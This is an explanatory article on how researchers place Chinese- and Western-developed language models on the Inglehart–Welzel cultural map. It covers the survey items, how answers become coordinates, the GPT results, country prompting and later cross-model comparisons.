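# Where Chinese-developed and Western-developed language models fall on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map

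## The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map and where China and the West sit on it

The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map places countries on two axes according to their people's answers to ten survey questions. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed it to compare values across societies. Researchers now put the same questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and plot their answers among the countries. This is one way to test whether a chatbot built by a Chinese company answers questions about values more like people in China or more like people in Sweden or the United States. The map needs to be read with care because China and Sweden are both on the secular side of one axis but far apart on the other.

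### The surveys and the two axes

Most of the data come from the World Values Survey (WVS), a network of researchers that has run national surveys since 1981. The network has interviewed representative samples, mostly face to face, in 97 countries that hold almost 90 percent of the world's population, according to the Institute for Futures Studies in *World Values Survey*. The questionnaire has about 250 questions, and the researchers run a new round, called a wave, every few years. A sister project, the European Values Study, asks many of the same questions in Europe. The merged dataset is called the Integrated Values Surveys (IVS).

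Inglehart found in 1997 that two dimensions accounted for over half of the differences between countries on more than twenty questions, on subjects from politics to economic life and sexual behaviour. He used factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions underlying many correlated answers. The first analysis used surveys from 1990–1991. Repeating it with the 1995–1998 surveys, which covered 23 more countries, produced the same two dimensions, according to *Exploring the Unknown* (2011). Inglehart and Wayne Baker published the map of 65 societies in 2000. Their article, *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, found that values changed greatly as economies developed, but that distinct cultural traditions persisted.

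The vertical axis (here the secular axis) runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top. Traditional societies give more weight to religion, authority and the nation. The horizontal axis (the self-expression axis) runs from survival values on the left to self-expression values on the right. Survival values put economic and physical security first, while self-expression values favour autonomy, tolerance and participation. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the horizontal axis as people's freedom from kinship obligations when they plan their lives.

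### The ten map items

Ten questions or indices, called the map items, determine a country's position on the map. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis on AI evaluation, reproduces their loadings from the WVS documentation. A loading shows how closely an item is associated with its axis, with values nearer to 1 indicating a closer link.

| Map item | Axis | Answer that raises the score on that axis | Loading |
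|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | Secular | God is not important in my life | 0.70 |
| Autonomy index | Secular | Children should learn independence and determination | 0.61 |
| Justifiability of abortion | Secular | Justifiable | 0.61 |
| National pride | Secular | Not proud of my nationality | 0.60 |
| Respect for authority | Secular | More respect for authority would be bad | 0.51 |
| Happiness | Self-expression | Very happy | 0.59 |
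| Post-materialist index | Self-expression | Free speech and a say in government come first | 0.59 |
| Justifiability of homosexuality | Self-expression | Justifiable | 0.58 |
| Petition signing | Self-expression | I have signed one | 0.54 |
| Trust in people | Self-expression | Most people can be trusted | 0.44 |

Two of the items combine several answers. For the autonomy index, respondents look at a list of qualities and pick those that children should learn at home. Independence and determination move the score in one direction, and obedience and religious faith move it in the other, on a scale from −2 to 2. For the post-materialist index, respondents choose the two most important of four goals for their country: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. Someone who picks the first two counts as a materialist, someone who picks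 the last two counts as a post-materialist, and everyone else falls in between.

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists ten-point scales for God, abortion and homosexuality, but only two options for trust, that most people can be trusted or that one must be careful. The abortion and homosexuality questions have the same format but load on different axes. The table gives only the main axis for each item, although in the usual statistical procedure every item has some weight on both.

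Other questions would have worked nearly as well. According to Johnson, belief in heaven and hell, views on gender roles, and the choice between the environment and economic growth all correlate with the axes at above 0.75. Johnson says some relevant questions were left out because the items had to stay comparable from wave to wave.

### From answers to coordinates

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map in order to place OpenAI's GPT models on it, and later researchers have often followed their method. They took 393,536 individual survey responses from 112 countries and territories, gathered between 2005 and 2022. First they standardised the answers, so that a ten-step scale and a two-step scale became comparable. Then they ran a principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted combinations of answers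 that capture the most variation, and rotated the result so that each item went mainly with one component. Finally they stretched and shifted the two scores with the formulas that the WVS Association prescribes:

- self-expression coordinate = 1.81 × first component + 0.38
- secular coordinate = 1.61 × second component − 0.01

A country's position for one survey year is the average over its respondents, and its position on the map is the average over its survey years. Five countries, including Egypt and Qatar, were excluded because at least one item had no valid answers there, which left 107. Because the method averages up to three waves, a country whose values changed quickly after 2005 appears between its older and newer positions.

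Other researchers build the map differently. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, kept only the 88 countries with complete data and ran the component analysis on country averages instead of individuals. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) uses an unweighted average of the standardised answers on each axis instead of component weights. A coordinate of 1.5 in one study is therefore not the same position as 1.5 in another, and a model's position is meaningful only in comparison with countries whose positions were calculated the same way.

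### Where China and the Western countries lie

The latest edition of the map dates from February 2023 and covers 111 countries or societies, according to Leuphana University Lüneburg's *New World Values Survey* (2023). The World Values Survey published the exact coordinates in an accompanying spreadsheet. The map's most recent surveys date from 2017 to 2022, and GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* lists China, the United States, Great Britain, Sweden, Germany and Japan among its countries.

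The map sorts countries and territories into eight cultural zones: Confucian, Protestant Europe, Catholic Europe, Orthodox Europe, English-speaking, Latin America, West and South Asia, and African-Islamic. *The Inglehart-Welzel World Cultural Map (2020)*, a preliminary edition from the World Values Survey, puts China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao in the Confucian zone, at the top of the map. Sweden and Germany are in Protestant Europe, in the upper right. Britain is in the English-speaking zone, also far to the right but lower than Sweden.

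The United States is atypical of the Western group. Johnson describes it as more religious and nationalist than other industrial democracies, yet strongly self-expressive, and places it to the left of Australia and the Nordic countries on the 2022 map. An American model that answered exactly like the American public would therefore not be next to Sweden on the map.

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, picked nine places on the outer boundary of the countries plotted on the map: Moldova, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Sweden, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ghana and Jordan. Jordan and Ghana, in the lower left, contrast most clearly with Protestant Europe because they differ from it on both axes.

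China differs from Protestant Europe mainly on the survival versus self-expression axis. Its secular values predate its recent economic growth. *Emancipating Sexuality*, which uses a related index of secular values, finds that China and Japan both started from an unusually high level, which partly explains why the index rose less there than the improvement in people's opportunities would predict.

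We can estimate the remaining gap from the distances Tao and colleagues report between several countries and one fixed point on their map, the position of GPT-4o. Finland is 0.20 units from that point and Taiwan is 2.40, so the two must be between 2.20 and 2.60 units apart. The same arithmetic gives the other rows below.

| From Finland to | Distance in map units |
|---|---|
| Switzerland | 0.25–0.65 |
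| Luxembourg | 0.39–0.79 |
| Taiwan | 2.20–2.60 |
| Ghana | 3.75–4.15 |
| Jordan | 3.90–4.30 |

Taiwan shares the Confucian zone with China but has its own political system and survey results, so its distance from Finland is only a rough guide to China's. That distance is several times the distance from Finland to Switzerland and a little over half the distance from Finland to Jordan.

Most of the distance between Finland and Taiwan has to be horizontal. Even if Taiwan stood a full unit above Finland on the secular axis, a large difference for two places that are both on the secular side, Pythagoras' theorem would still put them 1.96 to 2.40 units apart on the self-expression axis. A model that moved from Protestant Europe towards the Confucian zone would therefore travel mainly to the left. It could do so by reporting less happiness or less trust, rating homosexuality as less justifiable,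 showing less readiness to sign petitions, putting order and prices ahead of free speech, or any mixture of these. We cannot tell from the coordinate alone which of these changes caused the move, or whether the mixture resembles the answers of people in China.

China is to the left of the United States on the map and also above it, which reflects less weight on God and less national pride. Sweden is also above the United States, so if a Chinese model turns out more secular than an American one, that alone is poor evidence that it resembles the Chinese public. The comparison has to rely mostly on the self-expression axis.

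### Objections to the map as a description of people

A country's point on the map is an average, and few respondents fall exactly on it. *Researchers develop a method for creating maps*, from the University of the Philippines, describes research that plots individual respondents as well as countries, so that each country appears as a cloud of points around its mean. In the usual form of the analysis, the component scores have a standard deviation of one across all respondents, which the official formula converts to 1.81 units on the self-expression axis. Ordinary differences between people are therefore not much smaller than the gap between Finland and Taiwan.

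Inglehart defended the map as a good description of societies. Johnson quotes his figure that the two dimensions explain 71 percent of the variation between societies. The share is much lower for individuals, with the two components accounting for 39 percent of the variation in the responses that Tao and colleagues analysed. The map is therefore a good summary of how China differs from Sweden but a poor guide to how one Chinese respondent differs from another. This matters for language models because a model gives one set of answers at a time, and placing it on the map means comparing those answers with the mean of a whole population.

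A related criticism is that reducing ten answers to two coordinates loses information. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that two models with identical coordinates may disagree on individual questions. The same is true of countries. *Cultures as networks of cultural traits* (2020) keeps the ten variables but proposes measuring a culture as a network of connected traits, which preserves the links between answers that are lost in averaging them on two axes.

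The map's defenders point to its stability. Country positions in successive survey waves correlate at 0.92 on one axis and 0.95 on the other, according to Johnson's thesis, and Abels and colleagues cite independent studies that found similar dimensions. Inglehart thought that anyone who measured the basic values of a broad range of societies would find it hard to miss the self-expression dimension. This is a strong argument against the suspicion that the axes are an accident of one dataset. But the map still loses detail, and explaining why a model lands where it does requires looking at its ten answers.

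The zones are the weakest part of the map. The Institute for Futures Studies warns that the published maps are "manually drawn and therefore approximate". The zone names mix religion, language and geography, and *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that the Philippines sits in the Latin American zone. In the network study's new plot of the countries, the groups clustered but also overlapped. Supporters of the zones argue that the clusters reflect real history, and *Reciprocity or community* (2021) traces them to shared religion and old political ties. That may well be true, but the exact borders are still drawn by hand. A model's distance to a named country is therefore firmer evidence about the model than the zone in which its point falls.

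As populations grow richer and better educated, they tend to move towards the upper right of the map, which the World Values Survey calls an "emancipatory moral progression". Johnson rejects that reading and treats the axes as describing how societies organise authority and meaning, with neither end better than the other. Her reading is safer for comparing models. A model further to the right gives more self-expressive answers, but survey averages can't establish whether those answers are better.

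### The models and their makers

The comparison concerns the following families of models. Developer origin here means the country where the company that built the model is based.

| Model family | Developer | Developer origin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | China |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | China |
| Yi | 01.AI | China |
| ERNIE | Baidu | China |
| GPT | OpenAI | United States |
| Claude | Anthropic | United States |
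| Llama | Meta | United States |
| Gemini, Gemma | Google | United States |
| Phi | Microsoft | United States |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | France |

The "Western" developers in this field are mostly American, and none of these companies comes from a Protestant European country. A Western model that falls near Sweden or Finland on the map therefore doesn't match its developer's home country.

A model's origin can also differ from its intended market. Saudi and Chinese institutions developed AceGPT for Arabic speakers, and Nguyen and Ahmad classify it as Saudi-Chinese by origin but Middle Eastern by intended use.

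## How a language model is given a position on the map

Researchers place a language model on the cultural map by treating it as a survey respondent. They give the model the ten map items, turn its answers into numbers and calculate its coordinates in the same way as those of the countries. Tao and colleagues established this approach in a study released as a preprint in 2023 and published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024. It covers five OpenAI models released between May 2020 and May 2024: GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. OpenAI has since replaced all five, so the results don't describe its current models, but researchers still use the method.

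### Putting the questions

Each prompt had two parts. The first described the respondent: "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." The second contained the question, the answer options, and an instruction to reply with a score or an option and no reasons. For happiness, the scale ran from 1 (very happy) to 4 (not at all happy), and the prompt ended with "Your score number:" so that the model had only to add a digit. The researchers reworded the instructions for each question until the models reliably returned only an answer.

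A model's answer can change with small changes in wording, so Tao and colleagues wrote ten versions of the prompt's first sentence. Nine combine "an average", "a typical" or "a" with "human being", "person" or "individual". The tenth describes the respondent as a world citizen. With ten items, that makes 100 prompts per model. The researchers tested GPT-3 on only the first version because OpenAI withdrew the model before they could try the others.

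They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to 0. At that setting, a model almost always gives its most likely answer. If it has a 55% probability of answering that most people can be trusted and a 45% probability of giving the opposite answer, it gives the first, and the data don't show how close the two were.

Two of the questions are hard to apply to a language model. One is whether the respondent has ever signed a petition, which no model has done in the survey's sense. The other is how proud the respondent is of their nationality, but the standard prompt doesn't specify one. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* leaves out the nationality question whenever its prompts name no country, on the grounds that it is then undefined. Tao and colleagues kept it, so one of the five secular items in their baseline is about pride in an unspecified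 nation.

The researchers then converted some answers into index scores. University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data* gives the formulas. For the autonomy index, each quality scores 1 if the respondent picks it and 2 if not, and the index is the sum of the scores for religious faith and obedience minus the sum for independence and determination. A model that picks independence and determination but neither of the other two gets (2 + 2) − (1 + 1) = 2, the highest possible score. The post-materialist index is 1 for two materialist goals, 2 for one of each kind and 3 for two post-materialist goals.

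### What principal component analysis does

Standardising an answer means subtracting the average answer of all survey respondents, then dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely their answers spread. A standardised answer of 0 is average, and +1 is one standard deviation above average.

Principal component analysis reduces the ten standardised answers to two numbers. With only two questions, say on petitions and homosexuality, each respondent can be plotted as a dot, with one question on each axis. If people who sign petitions also tend to accept homosexuality, the dots form a slanting cloud, and the analysis finds the line that runs along its length. Each respondent's position on that line is a single number that replaces both answers. Less information is lost when the answers are more closely correlated. For two standardised questions with a correlation r of zero or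 more, the line captures (1 + r)/2 of the variation, which is half when the questions are uncorrelated and three quarters when r is 0.5.

With ten questions the cloud has ten dimensions, but the procedure is the same. The first component is the direction in which respondents differ most. The second is the direction at right angles to the first in which they differ most. Each component gives every question a weight. A rotation called varimax then turns the two directions together so that each question weighs mainly on one of them, without changing the total variation they capture.

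The averages, standard deviations and weights come from the human survey data alone. A model's position is then calculated from its answers using these fixed values, so adding a model to the map doesn't move any country.

### A worked example

The example below uses an imaginary model's answers to the five self-expression items. The averages and standard deviations come from *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, which computed them from World Values Survey respondents. Tao and colleagues' figures will differ slightly because they used other survey years and added the European Values Study. For happiness, trust and petitions, low numbers indicate self-expression, so the signs for those items are reversed.

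| Item | Imaginary model's answer | Average respondent | Standard deviation | Standardised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 2 (quite happy) | 1.89 | 0.727 | −0.15 |
| Trust in people | 2 (need to be careful) | 1.72 | 0.447 | −0.63 |
| Petition signing | 1 (have signed) | 2.20 | 0.814 | +1.47 |
| Homosexuality | 10 (always justifiable) | 3.58 | 3.21 | +2.00 |
| Post-materialist index | 2 (mixed) | 1.78 | 0.623 | +0.35 |

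The homosexuality row, for instance, is (10 − 3.58) / 3.21 = 2.00. The same step turns the five secular items into standardised answers. The component weights then combine all ten into two scores, PC1 for self-expression and PC2 for secular values. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the scores come out at PC1 = 1.5 and PC2 = 0.3. The official formula gives:

- x = 1.81 × 1.5 + 0.38 ≈ 3.10
- y = 1.61 × 0.3 − 0.01 ≈ 0.47

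The multipliers stretch the axes and the added constants shift the map, so a respondent who is average on both components lands at (0.38, −0.01). Tao and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of the ten wordings and used the mean of the ten points as the model's position.

The researchers compared a model with a country by measuring the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between their points, which is the square root of the sum of the squared horizontal and vertical gaps. Our model is at (3.10, 0.47). An imaginary country at (2.50, 1.27) is 0.60 units to its left and 0.80 above it, so the distance is 1. The measure counts both axes equally and ignores direction, so a model one unit more secular than a country is as far from it as a model one unit more self-expressive.

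### What the five GPT models showed

All five models fell on the self-expressive side of the map. Tao and colleagues found them closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and furthest from African-Islamic ones. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, and GPT-3.5-turbo was 0.24 from Sweden. But GPT-4's nearest country, Australia, was 0.86 units away.

The models' positions varied much more on the secular axis. Tao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o as more secular, GPT-3 and GPT-4 as near the world average, and GPT-4-turbo as more traditional, with no trend over time. Describing GPT-4-turbo as more traditional seems inconsistent with the distances they report, which put it only 0.21 units from the Netherlands and 0.28 from Switzerland, both secular countries. The finding about self-expression is more reliable.

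The paper suggests that the lean towards self-expression could come from the English prompts, skewed training text, or the values of developers based in the United States. Its design can't separate these explanations because every model came from the same American company and answered in the same language. Testing the effect of developer origin would require models developed in other countries.

Another early study, *Which Humans?* (2023) by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, reached a similar result by comparing language models' responses to psychological measures with large cross-cultural datasets. The models' responses were an outlier against the human data. On cognitive tasks they most resembled those of people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The resemblance was weaker for societies less like that group, with a correlation of −0.70 (−1 would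 be a perfect linear relationship). Tao and colleagues treat this work as independent support for their own finding, since the two teams processed the data differently. It does support the finding, but both studies concern OpenAI's GPT models, so it doesn't extend the finding to another developer.

### Country prompting

Tao and colleagues also tried to shift the models' positions by naming a country in the first sentence: "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand". They did this for all 107 countries and territories, using all ten wordings for every model except GPT-3, which again had only one. In an earlier test with five countries, including China, GPT-3 still misrepresented local values, but the newer models did better.

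| Model | Average distance to a country, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries with a better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

In the three later models, naming the country improved the fit for 71 to 81 percent of countries. GPT-3 improved for as many countries as GPT-4-turbo but moved much less, which the percentages don't show. The remaining error was also large, at 1.57 units, or about the distance between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay.

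The gains from country prompting went mostly to countries that had been far from GPT-4o's default position. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43 and its distance from Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. Its default answers happened to match Finland's averages much better than its answers as a Finn did. Of the five worst cases, only Taiwan was already distant, and asking GPT-4o to answer as a person from Taiwan increased the distance from 2.40 to 3.94. This is a reason for caution in any study that uses country prompting to find out what a model has learned about the Confucian zone.

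Newer models still have trouble there. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* tested one Chinese model, Qwen3.6-Plus, and three American ones (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash) on 40 countries. Naming the country cut the average distance by 61 to 71 percent, depending on the model, compared with 35 percent for GPT-4o in the older study. Yet four of the five countries and territories that the models placed least accurately were Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Part of the overall improvement may come from a difference in what the models were asked for, as explained below.

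### Why a model can land beyond every country

A country's coordinate averages the answers of thousands of people who disagree with one another, whereas a model can repeat a single answer. Even in a very tolerant country, some respondents give homosexuality a 3 or a 5, so the national average stays below 10. Nguyen and Ahmad found that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Phi3-Mini answered 10 to this question every time. Similarly, if three quarters of a population say that most people can be trusted, the country gets a standardised score of about +1.05, while a model that always gives that answer gets +1.61.

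The effect adds up across questions. If a model gives the most self-expressive answer to all five questions on the horizontal axis, its standardised answers average 1.65, based on the averages and standard deviations in the table above. The most self-expressive country in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* reaches 0.75 on the same equal-weight scale. A population could reach 1.65 only if every member gave those five answers.

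A model can fall outside the range of countries without giving extreme answers to every question. The imaginary model in the worked example has a mean of 0.61, which is inside that range. If its answer on trust changed from "need to be careful" to "can be trusted", its mean would rise to 1.06, higher than any country's. Changing the answer to that one two-option question moves the model 0.45 units, more than the average country's distance from the centre of the map, which is 0.40 units.

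Forced answers can also push a model to the left. About 72 percent of respondents say that you need to be careful with people. A model that gives this majority answer scores −0.63 on trust, although the population it imitates averages zero by definition. The model is prompted to answer as an "average human being", but the average lies between the question's two options, so no single answer can match it.

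A position outside the range of national averages would not be unusual for an individual. On the individual-level scale, the illustrative coordinate of x = 3.10 is 1.5 standard deviations above the average respondent. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one respondent in fifteen is further to the right. The maps of individual respondents that the University of the Philippines describes would be a fairer background for plotting a model than a map of national averages.

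Overshooting still carries some information, because a model that always rates homosexuality 10 differs from the Swedish public, which is divided. But the model's distance past the edge reflects its uniformity as much as its values, so it doesn't show that the model holds Swedish values more strongly than Swedes do. The ceiling also hides differences between models, since two models that both answer 10 score the same on that item even if one would have answered higher on a longer scale.

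### How later studies score the answers

Later researchers kept the ten items but changed the calculations. The choice that matters most is whether to run the component analysis on individual people's responses or on country averages.

| Study | What the component analysis uses | What the model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 393,536 individual responses | One answer per item and wording |
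| Nguyen and Ahmad | Averages for 88 countries | One answer per item and wording |
| *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* | No component analysis, equal weights | An estimated share of the population for each answer option |

Sources describe two ways to place countries on the map. The University of Denver builds the two axes from factor scores for each country, and Johnson also describes the map as an analysis of national-level indicators. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the second method, in which every respondent gets two scores and a country's position is the survey-weighted average of its respondents' scores. Tao and colleagues used this second method.

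The items line up more closely with the axes when answers are averaged by country, because individual differences within a country cancel out. In the University of Denver's figures for 65 societies, the importance of God correlates at 0.91 with the secular axis, and trust correlates at 0.56 with the self-expression axis. The loadings reported earlier for the same items are lower, at 0.70 and 0.44, as one would expect from individual answers. *Cultures as networks of cultural traits* reran the analysis on the averages of 54 countries and got the same 71 percent that Inglehart reported for societies, far above the share for individuals.

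The choice also changes the size of a map unit. Countries differ from one another less than people do, so country averages have a smaller standard deviation, and dividing by it gives larger scores. If the country averages on homosexuality had a standard deviation of 2 (an invented figure) around the same mean, an answer of 10 would score +3.2 instead of +2.0. The countries' scores would grow in the same proportion, so the order of countries and models along the axis could stay the same while every distance on the map grew.

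Nguyen and Ahmad analysed country averages but kept the constants 1.81 and 1.61, which Tao and colleagues had applied to individual scores. They don't mention a varimax rotation in their methods section, and without one the first component is likely to mix the two axes. They put GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18) and consider this close to a reference position of (3.35, 0.50) from the earlier study. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the two maps have different units. Comparing GPT-4o's nearest countries on each map would be a better check. Comparisons between models on Nguyen and Ahmad's map don't have this problem because they calculated every model's position the same way.

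*Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, published in September 2026, gives each component equal weight. Like Tao and colleagues, it standardises the answers using individual respondents, but it does not stretch or shift the final scores, so countries lie within about 0.70 units of zero on each axis. The method is easy to check and treats people and models identically. Its weights are less neutral than "equal" suggests, because it counts independence, determination, religious faith and obedience as four separate components, which make up half of the secular axis. The usual analysis combines them into a single index, which is one of five items.

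The study also changes the question by asking the model to estimate how a population would answer, with a probability for each option, and it averages ten such estimates. If a model estimates that 30 percent of people are trusting and 70 percent are careful, its trust score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7, an intermediate value that a forced choice cannot produce. Most of the overshoot disappears. Across all prompts, the models' self-expression scores ran from −0.52 to 0.85, compared with −0.84 to 0.75 for the real countries, and no model scored above the highest country's score on the secular axis. Most of those prompts named a country, which also helps keep the answers within the human range.

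Asking a model to estimate what other people think solves the ceiling problem, but it tests the model's knowledge. A model could describe the Chinese public perfectly and still give quite different answers when a user asks for its own view. The forced choice is cruder but closer to what happens when a user asks for the model's view. The two kinds of prompt therefore measure different things, even when their results appear on the same map.

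*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* presents the model with situations that embody the survey items and records the probability of an answer, from 0 to 1. It then converts that probability to the item's original scale, so 0.8 becomes 8.2 on a scale from 1 to 10 and 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 2. This compromise allows scores between the survey's options while still having the model respond to a situation instead of estimating a poll.

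In the equal-weight study, China's coordinates are based on ten of the thirteen components because survey data are missing. The study keeps a component for a country only if more than half of the respondents have a valid answer in every survey wave it uses. For China, this rule excludes the importance of God, religious faith as a quality for children, and petition signing. The study scores the models on the same ten components when it compares them with China. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it leaves out two of the questions about religion and one of the five items on the self-expression axis, where China and Protestant Europe differ most.

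## Where Chinese and Western models have landed

Chinese and Western models have mostly landed on the self-expression side of the map. There is little sign that Chinese models sit further left, where China is. Results are more scattered on the traditional–secular axis, where two models from the same company can be very far apart.

### Ten models with coordinates

The most detailed figures come from a study Nguyen and Ahmad published in August 2026. They tested twelve models in English: four Chinese, six American, one French, and the Saudi-Chinese AceGPT. Each model answered the ten map items under the ten neutral wordings that Tao and colleagues used, and its position is the average of the ten resulting points. They queried the GPT and Claude models on 6 May 2026 at the providers' default temperature. They ran downloadable, open-weight versions of the other models on 7 July at temperature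 0.

Llama3.1-8B and AceGPT-7B declined to answer some of the items, so only ten of the twelve models have a position on the map. In the names below, the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The last column is calculated from the coordinates.

| Model | Developer origin | Self-expression | Secular | Nearest other model (distance) |
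|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 | Qwen2.5-3B (0.93) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 | Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.93) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 | Phi3-Mini (0.68) |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 | GPT-4o (0.52) |
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 | Yi-6B (0.52) |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 | Mistral-7B (2.40) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 | Gemma2-2B (1.77) |
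| Gemma2-2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1.77) |
| Phi3-Mini | United States | 3.00 | −1.16 | Qwen2.5-7B (0.68) |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 | Phi3-Mini (0.75) |

The group averages depend heavily on a few models:

| Group | Self-expression | Secular |
|---|---|---|
| Six Western models | 3.09 | −0.29 |
| Four Chinese models | 2.80 | 1.92 |
| Western models without GPT-4o-mini | 2.50 | 0.00 |
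| Chinese models without the two smallest Qwen models | 3.33 | −0.04 |

Chinese and Western models hardly differ on self-expression. The Chinese models' average is 0.29 units to the left of the Western models' average, in the direction of China. That is less than a sixth of the distance between Finland and Taiwan, which are at least 1.96 units apart on this axis on Tao and colleagues' map. The fraction is probably even smaller, because Nguyen and Ahmad's method tends to spread countries further apart. The direction of the difference also depends on one model, GPT-4o-mini, which is far to the right of all the others. Without it, the Western average is to the left of the Chinese one.

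The gap on the secular axis looks much larger, at 2.20 units. It comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, which score almost 4, while the other two Chinese models are close to the Western average. Of the 210 ways to pick four of these ten models, 22 give a secular gap at least this large in either direction, so chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in ten. This calculation overstates the evidence for a difference because it treats the four Chinese models as independent, though three belong to the same generation of the same family. Changing the prompt's tone can also move a single model by up to 2.4 units, which is more than the gap.

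Model size may explain part of the gap. The three smallest models in the table have the three highest secular scores, and one of them is Google's Gemma2-2B. Phi3-Mini doesn't fit this pattern, since it has 3.8 billion parameters and scores −1.16. Size also doesn't account for the whole gap, because the three open-weight Western models still average only −0.19. But developer origin can't explain the difference between Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which come from the same company and are 4.82 units apart, more than twice the distance between the Chinese and Western averages.

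Comparing individual models also shows little grouping by origin. GPT-4o's two closest neighbours are both Chinese models, Yi-6B and then Qwen2.5-7B, while GPT-4o-mini is 3.05 units away from it. Four of the ten models have a nearest neighbour from the other group, compared with about five expected if origin had no bearing on position.

### Close to the West or inside it

A model is nearest to the West if the closest country to it is Western, however far away that country is. This is almost always true of a model beyond the right-hand edge. A model is inside a Western zone only if it lies among the countries there, about as close to them as they are to one another. In Tao and colleagues' study, GPT-4o met this standard. GPT-4 did not clearly meet it, as it was about four times as far from its nearest country as GPT-4o was from its own.

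Nguyen and Ahmad plot their 88 countries on a chart but don't list the coordinates, so readers can't calculate exactly how far Qwen2.5-7B is from China or Sweden from the paper alone. They can calculate the position of the average country, though. Nguyen and Ahmad standardised the country averages before the component analysis, so the mean score on each component is zero, which the official formula converts to (0.38, −0.01).

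All ten models are to the right of the average country on the map. The Chinese-developed Qwen2.5-7B is 3.00 units to the right, compared with 0.90 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.50 for Google's Gemma2-2B.

Several of the models are too far from Protestant Europe on the secular axis to match it closely. GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B, Phi3-Mini and Qwen2.5-7B are all less secular than the average country, whereas Sweden and Germany are in the upper right of the map. The two small Qwen models, by contrast, are above 2.6 on the secular axis, where the chart of countries stops, so they are more secular than any country it shows. Qwen2.5-3B gave nearly the same answers however the researchers phrased the prompt, so its position is unlikely to be an accident of wording.

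GPT-4o and Yi-6B are the models most likely to belong among Western countries. They are well to the right and slightly more secular than average, which would put them closer to the English-speaking countries than to Sweden. However, Nguyen and Ahmad's method left out the rotation step, and this may have mixed the two axes. Tao and colleagues placed GPT-4o very close to Finland, a secular country, while Nguyen and Ahmad put it just 0.19 units above the average country on the secular axis. Both teams asked the same ten questions, so the difference may come from changes OpenAI made to the model between the studies or from how the two maps were built. Either way, a secular coordinate from a single study is weak evidence about a model.

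Averaging can also make models look more alike than they are. The mean of all ten positions is (2.97, 0.59), and Nguyen and Ahmad note that this is within 0.39 units of their reference position from the earlier study, (3.35, 0.50). But the individual models are 2.10 units from the reference on average, and the mean is close to it only because they lie on different sides and their differences mostly cancel out. The closest of the ten is Yi-6B, a Chinese model, at 0.08 units. The replication supports the claim that models lean towards self-expression, since all ten do, but it doesn't establish that they share a common position.

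### The Economist's test of 25 models

*The Economist* published a larger comparison, *AI models' values are very different from most people's*, on 25 June 2026. It tested 25 models from American, Chinese and European developers. The positions below come from writers who reproduced or described the magazine's chart. The writers give relative positions without coordinates, and they don't say how many times the magazine repeated each question or how it handled refusals.

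The Economist asked the models questions in English on subjects including petitions and God, according to *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence*, a report by the Czech news site Newstream. Most of the models fell in the secular and self-expressive quarter of the map. According to *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), from the Italian news site Il Post, the only model outside the self-expressive half was Talkie, which was trained only on texts published before 1931, and even Talkie was less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa.

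Il Post reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both scored beyond Sweden, the most self-expressive country on the map. In *AI Worldviews* (2026), the investor Tomasz Tunguz, who reproduced the chart, also describes the two as neighbours at the far end of the axis. If Chinese models leaned towards the Chinese public, Qwen should have been to the left of the American models, but it was among the furthest to the right. Part of that distance may be overshoot from uniform answers, but this applies to Gemini as well, so it doesn't explain why Qwen isn't further left.

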